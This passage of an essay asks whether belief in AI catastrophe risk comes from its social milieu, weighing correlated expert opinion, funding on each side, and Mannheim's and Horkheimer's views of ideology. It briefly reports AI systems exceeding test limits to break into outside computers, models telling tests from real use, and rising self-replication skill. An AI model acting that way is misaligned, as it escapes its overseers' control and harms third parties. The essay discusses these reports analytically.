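This calculation treats the experts as independent: if she already knew whether a catastrophe was coming, learning what one expert thinks would not help her guess what the others think. But suppose she finds out that all ten went through the same few fellowships, read the same books and follow the same senior figures, and she decides that together they count as only two independent experts. The odds are then 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

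| Independent experts that the ten are worth | Odds | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The more the ten experts tend to make the same mistakes, the fewer independent experts they are worth. If the correlation between their errors is r, a common approximation is that they are worth 10 / (1 + 9r) independent experts. That is two if r is about 0.44, and about five if r is only 0.1. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for experts on AI risk, so neither critics nor believers can say which row of the table is right.

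If the civil servant stayed at 91% after deciding that the ten experts counted as only two independent ones, she would be making a mistake. Her calculation assumed the experts were independent, so she can see this without choosing between White and Leiter. She would have to give up (b) at the 10% mark, at least until she found other evidence.

But learning about the milieu can't take her below 1%. Even if she decided that the experts' opinions were worthless, she would only return to where she started, because the news weakens their testimony but isn't evidence that AI is safe. To lower her estimate further, a critic has to offer something that would be more likely if AI were safe, such as a long and well-funded search for signs of danger that found nothing. Her starting point also matters. Two independent experts would have raised an initial 20% to 50%, so a critic can't show that the danger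 is small just by showing that the experts are alike.

Experts can also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. If ten doctors look at one X-ray and all see a fracture, their agreement adds little to one competent doctor's reading, but the X-ray may be excellent evidence. The civil servant should therefore ask what the ten experts have seen.

### Evidence that a sceptic could check

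Part of the answer is an argument that she can examine for herself. In a simple version, it runs like this:

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and a system can learn to pursue something other than what its developers wanted.
2. For many different goals, a system has a better chance of success if it keeps running and gains more resources.
3. Companies are trying to build systems that are more capable than people at most kinds of work.
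4. If such a system pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to correct it or turn it off.

Anyone with some programming experience can check the first step, as Ruth did with her game. The third is public knowledge, since the companies announce it. The second is harder to check, and even some people who worry about AI think the usual arguments for power-seeking are weak, as Turner's criticisms show. The fourth is also harder, because nobody can test it directly on systems that don't exist yet.

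So the argument only partly frees a reader from her milieu's influence. She doesn't need to trust anyone about step 1, but her view of step 4 will depend on her sense of what is plausible, which she may have acquired from the people around her, just as Cohen may have acquired his at Oxford. She may also have met only the objections that believers like to answer. If she wants to reduce this influence, she should find the best critic of step 4 and read that person's work directly.

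Recent evidence comes from several sources, which differ in their ties to the circles where the belief began. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 with a second edition in February 2026, reviews research for governments. Around a hundred experts contributed, and some 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2025 edition found that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. The 2026 edition said that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause such a loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills, and that models more often distinguished tests from real use.

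Its panel makes it more independent than any publication by a group that Open Philanthropy funds, and its conclusions are more cautious than those of many believers. However, Bengio, who chairs it, was already worried about AI when he took the job. It also mainly reviews other people's studies, some of which AI safety organisations produced. Counting the review and those studies as separate evidence repeats the civil servant's mistake with her ten experts.

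Government evaluators test AI systems themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the success rate on its simplified tests of skills needed for self-replication had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Taxpayers fund the institute, but it has hired people from AI companies and safety organisations, and worries that began in the AI safety milieu help to explain why it tests for self-replication. Those worries explain much less well why the systems pass. The tests could have shown no improvement, and a government whose officials thought the subject silly could run similar ones. However, the results don't show that the systems would take steps towards self-replication without being asked.

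Reported incidents are more direct evidence of whether developers can control their systems. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their systems had gone beyond the limits of a test and broken into other organisations' computers. A company has little to gain from admitting that it lost control of a product, though it might exaggerate how powerful its products are, and at least one of the affected organisations reported the break-in itself. So the basic facts don't depend on the milieu. Explanations of why the systems did it may depend on it more, because some of the outside investigators came from AI safety organisations. A reader can accept that a break-in happened and still ask whether the system was pursuing a goal of its own or following badly written instructions too literally.

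These incidents support step 1 and show that restrictions on present systems can fail. They don't show that a much more capable system would escape for good, or that its escape would lead to extinction. They don't help settle (c), which depends partly on values. They count somewhat against (d), because some of the companies that reported them say they put safety first.

The civil servant can add this evidence the way she added the experts. Suppose she is at about 4%, or odds of 4 to 99, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Her odds become 12 to 99, which is about 11%. She would then hold (b) at the 10% mark again, this time on evidence she could check without trusting the ten experts. The factor of three is invented, and a sceptic who thinks such accidents happen with any new software might choose a number close to one. If she then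 hears of another incident, she shouldn't simply multiply by three again, because two break-ins that resulted from the same faulty test setup are no more independent than two experts from the same fellowship.

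## Running the same test on sceptics, accelerationists and critics

If a third of believers gave up (c) on learning where it came from, a critic still couldn't say that AI risk believers were unusual, because perhaps a third of any group would give up a view about AI on learning its origin. To find out, he would have to apply the same four conditions to people who disagree with the believers, asking whether something caused or sustained their own view without their knowing it, and whether learning this would make them give it up.

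Three groups are useful comparisons: academics who think people exaggerate the danger, investors and companies that want faster development (often called accelerationists), and critics who trace belief in AI risk to its donors.

### Sceptics in universities

A sceptic's counterpart to (b) might be the belief that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is below 1%. This is also a forecast, and she could have got it from her own analysis or from the people around her. A sceptic who studied computer science in the 1990s had teachers who had seen AI researchers promise too much and lose their funding. If she dismissed AI risk because everyone she respected did, and then learned that none of them had examined the arguments, her belief might fail the test.

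Some well-known sceptics have also had a stake in the industry. Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu in 2015, when he compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started a company to develop an alternative to large language models. Neither man's employment shows that money affected his estimate of the danger, and both can give technical reasons for their estimates.

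Believers are sometimes tempted to guess at sceptics' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical arguments by the mistakes they think each one contains. They promise in the introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They were right to hold back, since a mistake in an argument doesn't show the motive behind it.

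Nobody seems to have published a record of who funds academic sceptics. The closest may be *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Large technology companies had funded more than half of the professors whose funding the Abdallas could trace. But the paper doesn't sort the professors by their views on AI risk, and the same companies employ many believers.

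### Investors, companies and their political committees

Accelerationists typically believe that faster AI development under light regulation would be best for nearly everyone. If true, this belief justifies the position of the companies developing AI, so it is as good a target for the test as (d).

Their political money is fairly easy to trace, because American election committees have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, its reports to the commission show that it has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

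The campaign for tighter regulation has industry money too. Scripps News reports that Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the recipient of Anthropic's money as a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. The two rival networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York.

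Investors know what they own, so telling them would change little. As with founders who believe (d), a critic would have to ask whether investors could admit that their shares had influenced their view. The critic would also have to rule out that the view came before the shares, since someone who expects AI to make everyone richer has a good reason to invest in it.

Voters are more like the villagers who didn't know who owned their newspaper. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the committee passed over $30 million through recently formed companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group has accused it of breaking the rules on disclosure. A voter who came to oppose regulation after seeing an advertisement might therefore have trouble finding out who paid for it.

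Such advertising may not change anyone's view of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the candidate behind the committees' largest bet in November, Senator Darline Graham, was defeated. She had received over $2 million in support from Leading the Future's network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. It was a bad year for Republicans, so her defeat is weak evidence about the advertising. Still, a critic who assumes that AI safety donors bought belief in (c) should notice that spending money doesn't always persuade people.

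### The critics and their foundations

Foundations pay for much of the research on AI's present harms, including work by critics of AI risk belief. Timnit Gebru launched her research institute, DAIR, in December 2021 with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. In October 2025 ten foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. Some of these funders also owe their wealth to technology. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus.

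Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The programme also covers subjects such as education and culture, so only part of the money is likely to reach people who criticise AI risk belief. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of AI ethics grants comparable to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

Critics have interests besides grants. Someone who has spent her career on discriminatory software may lose attention as well as funding if governments decide extinction is more urgent, so she has a reason to hope (c) is false.

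The critic who has been questioning Ruth believes that most people in AI safety hold (c) because donors promoted it. Suppose he first heard this in a graduate seminar that assigned Crary, along with Gebru and Torres, but none of the replies to them. A foundation that supports work on algorithmic discrimination now pays his salary. He knows all this, but he has never noticed that none of the seminar readings measured what AI safety researchers believed before anyone funded them.

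He objected to Ruth's reading list because it left out one side, so by his own standard he should now read the replies and look for the missing measurements. If he can't find them, he can still suspect the donors, but he has no reason left to say he knows what they did. If he gave up his belief for that reason, it would fail the test.

### Views that cost their holders money

Money is a poor explanation for a view that makes its holder poorer, so a critic of AI ethics would find it hard to argue that Gebru took her position for the salary. She lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, although Google said she had resigned.

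A risky statement is stronger evidence of what someone believes when people who don't believe it are unlikely to make it. Suppose employees could lose their jobs for signing a statement that their company's product may be dangerous. To use invented figures, perhaps 50% of the employees who are really worried would sign, but only 5% of the others. A worried employee is then ten times as likely to sign as an unworried one, so a signature is good evidence of worry. If the chief executive has already signed, signing is less risky, and perhaps 80% of the worried employees and 40% of the others would do so. A worried employee is then only twice as likely to sign, so a signature is weaker evidence.

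On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the list, counts 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

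If governments used such tools, many signatories' shares would probably lose value, so the letter counts against the view that AI company staff believe whatever makes them money. But signing it hurt them much less than a slowdown would. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and OpenAI endorsed the aim in a company statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories also wanted companies to slow down together, so that none would lose ground to its rivals. Still, 267 of them kept their names off the public list, which suggests that some expected signing to harm them.

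The letter doesn't show how many of them hold (a) or (b), either. Among the 70 signatories who left comments, one Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. But a manager on Anthropic's operations staff called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

Critics can also argue that warnings help the companies. A company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is advertising its power, and strict rules may be harder for small competitors to follow. Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could fit this reading. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting such models. Amodei instead warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation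 (training one model on another's output). A crackdown might reduce the danger, but it would also stop competitors from copying Anthropic's models cheaply. Willison doesn't accuse Anthropic of acting for that reason, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Both readings are plausible because a company can have interests on each side. A critic could test them by looking at which rules companies support and oppose. Market position would explain their warnings better if they support rules that mainly burden competitors and lobby against rules that would slow their own work, and less well if they support both kinds even when the rules would seriously hurt their own business. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter wrote that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

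People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he may still have a financial interest. But giving up a stake in a very valuable company is strong evidence that he means what he says.

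Making a sacrifice for a belief is much weaker evidence of how someone came to hold it than of his sincerity. A man who sells his house because a preacher has convinced him that the world will end on Friday has given up a lot for a belief that came entirely from the people around him. Such a sacrifice is evidence against money as the source of a belief, but the influence of friends and colleagues may still explain it.

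The same reasoning applies to doubts about the risk. One researcher told Politico that policymakers had skipped the question of whether the risk exists, and was afraid of losing funding for saying so. Believers should take those doubts as seriously as they would like sceptics to take Coxon's resignation.

### How to compare the results

A researcher running the experiment on believers, sceptics, accelerationists and critics, with an origin group, a bad-news group and a neutral group, would first have to make the disclosures equally detailed. If believers saw their own application forms while sceptics read a vague paragraph about industry money, believers would probably change their minds more often just because they had learned more. Few major investors would probably take part, so the accelerationists in the study might mostly be engineers and other supporters of faster development.

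If only the believers gave up their view because of its origin, the critic's charge would be much stronger. But the researcher should use the standards people recorded beforehand to check whether believers had been stricter with themselves. A sceptic whose belief had an equally bad origin might still keep it. If many sceptics had said they would drop a belief with such an origin and then kept theirs, part of the difference would come from the sceptics' inconsistency.

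Suppose instead that about the same share of each group gave up its view. The critic could still say that Ruth's belief had failed the test, but he couldn't offer this as a reason to prefer a rival view that failed just as often. A believer who gave up "above 10%" and a sceptic who gave up "below 1%" would both have to look at the evidence again, and until then neither could claim to know the odds.

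If nobody changed their mind, participants might have had other reasons for their beliefs, or the disclosures might have been too weak to have any effect. The researcher could check by adding a case in which people ought to change their minds. Participants could read a glowing review of a real vacuum cleaner, rate the machine, and then learn that its manufacturer wrote the review. If their ratings stayed the same, she couldn't conclude much from their unchanged views on AI.

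### Mannheim and Horkheimer

Even an experiment that included every group would leave a more general worry, which is that the critic and the researcher also learned their standards from other people.

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), Karl Mannheim distinguished two ways of calling an opponent's ideas ideological. Someone using the particular conception attributes a specific belief, such as an investor's opposition to regulation, to bias or interest. Someone using the total conception doubts the opponent's whole way of thinking, including his categories. Mannheim thought that people who used the total conception against their opponents should also apply it to themselves. He concluded that a social group's position shapes how all its members think about society, but exempted mathematics and much of natural science. On this view, (c) and the critic's objections to it both depend on people's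 social positions, while parts of (a) may not.

Mannheim denied that this made all outlooks equally good. He judged an outlook by whether it suited its time. One of his examples is a landowner who runs his estate as a capitalist business but still thinks of it in feudal terms.

Max Horkheimer, who was about to become the leading figure of the Frankfurt School, replied in 1930 with an essay called "A New Concept of Ideology?". *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas*, a history of the School's early theory that takes his side, sets out several of his objections:

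- If every outlook is ideological, calling one ideological no longer accuses anybody of anything.
- Mannheim treats the fact that an idea depends on its circumstances as a limit on its truth, but it is a limit only by comparison with an eternal truth that nobody has.
- He needs some way to tell which outlooks suit their time. Without a theory of society to supply one, his argument is circular.
- By matching outlooks to social groups, he loses sight of power and of what particular ideas do to people's lives.

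Mannheim might have answered that Horkheimer's own theory of society, which came from Marx, also had a history. Horkheimer could accept that and still defend the theory on its merits, since he didn't think having a history made an idea false.

The two men would give the critic different advice. If Mannheim is right, the critic can't tell Ruth that her belief comes from a milieu as though his own did not. He should look for people in other positions who can see what he misses, such as an AI safety engineer and someone who lost welfare payments because of faulty software. Mannheim hoped that intellectuals, because they came from many classes, could combine such partial views. This seems optimistic for AI, where many of the intellectuals went to the same few universities.

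If Horkheimer is right, the critic doesn't have to apologise for the history of his belief, but he does have to show something specific about (c), such as whose interests it serves, how they helped to spread it, and whom it harms. Ruth can use the same defence, because her fellowship doesn't discredit her belief any more than his seminar discredits his. Each of them needs evidence about what effect the origin of the other's belief had.

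Horkheimer's first objection mostly doesn't apply to Geuss's test, because people can pass it. Ruth passed the test on beliefs (a) and (c), although both had a history. Mannheim's claim is harder to answer, because it also applies to the standards by which she judged those beliefs. The critic has the same problem with his own standards, so before he questions Ruth again, he could ask her to choose which facts about his seminar he must consider.
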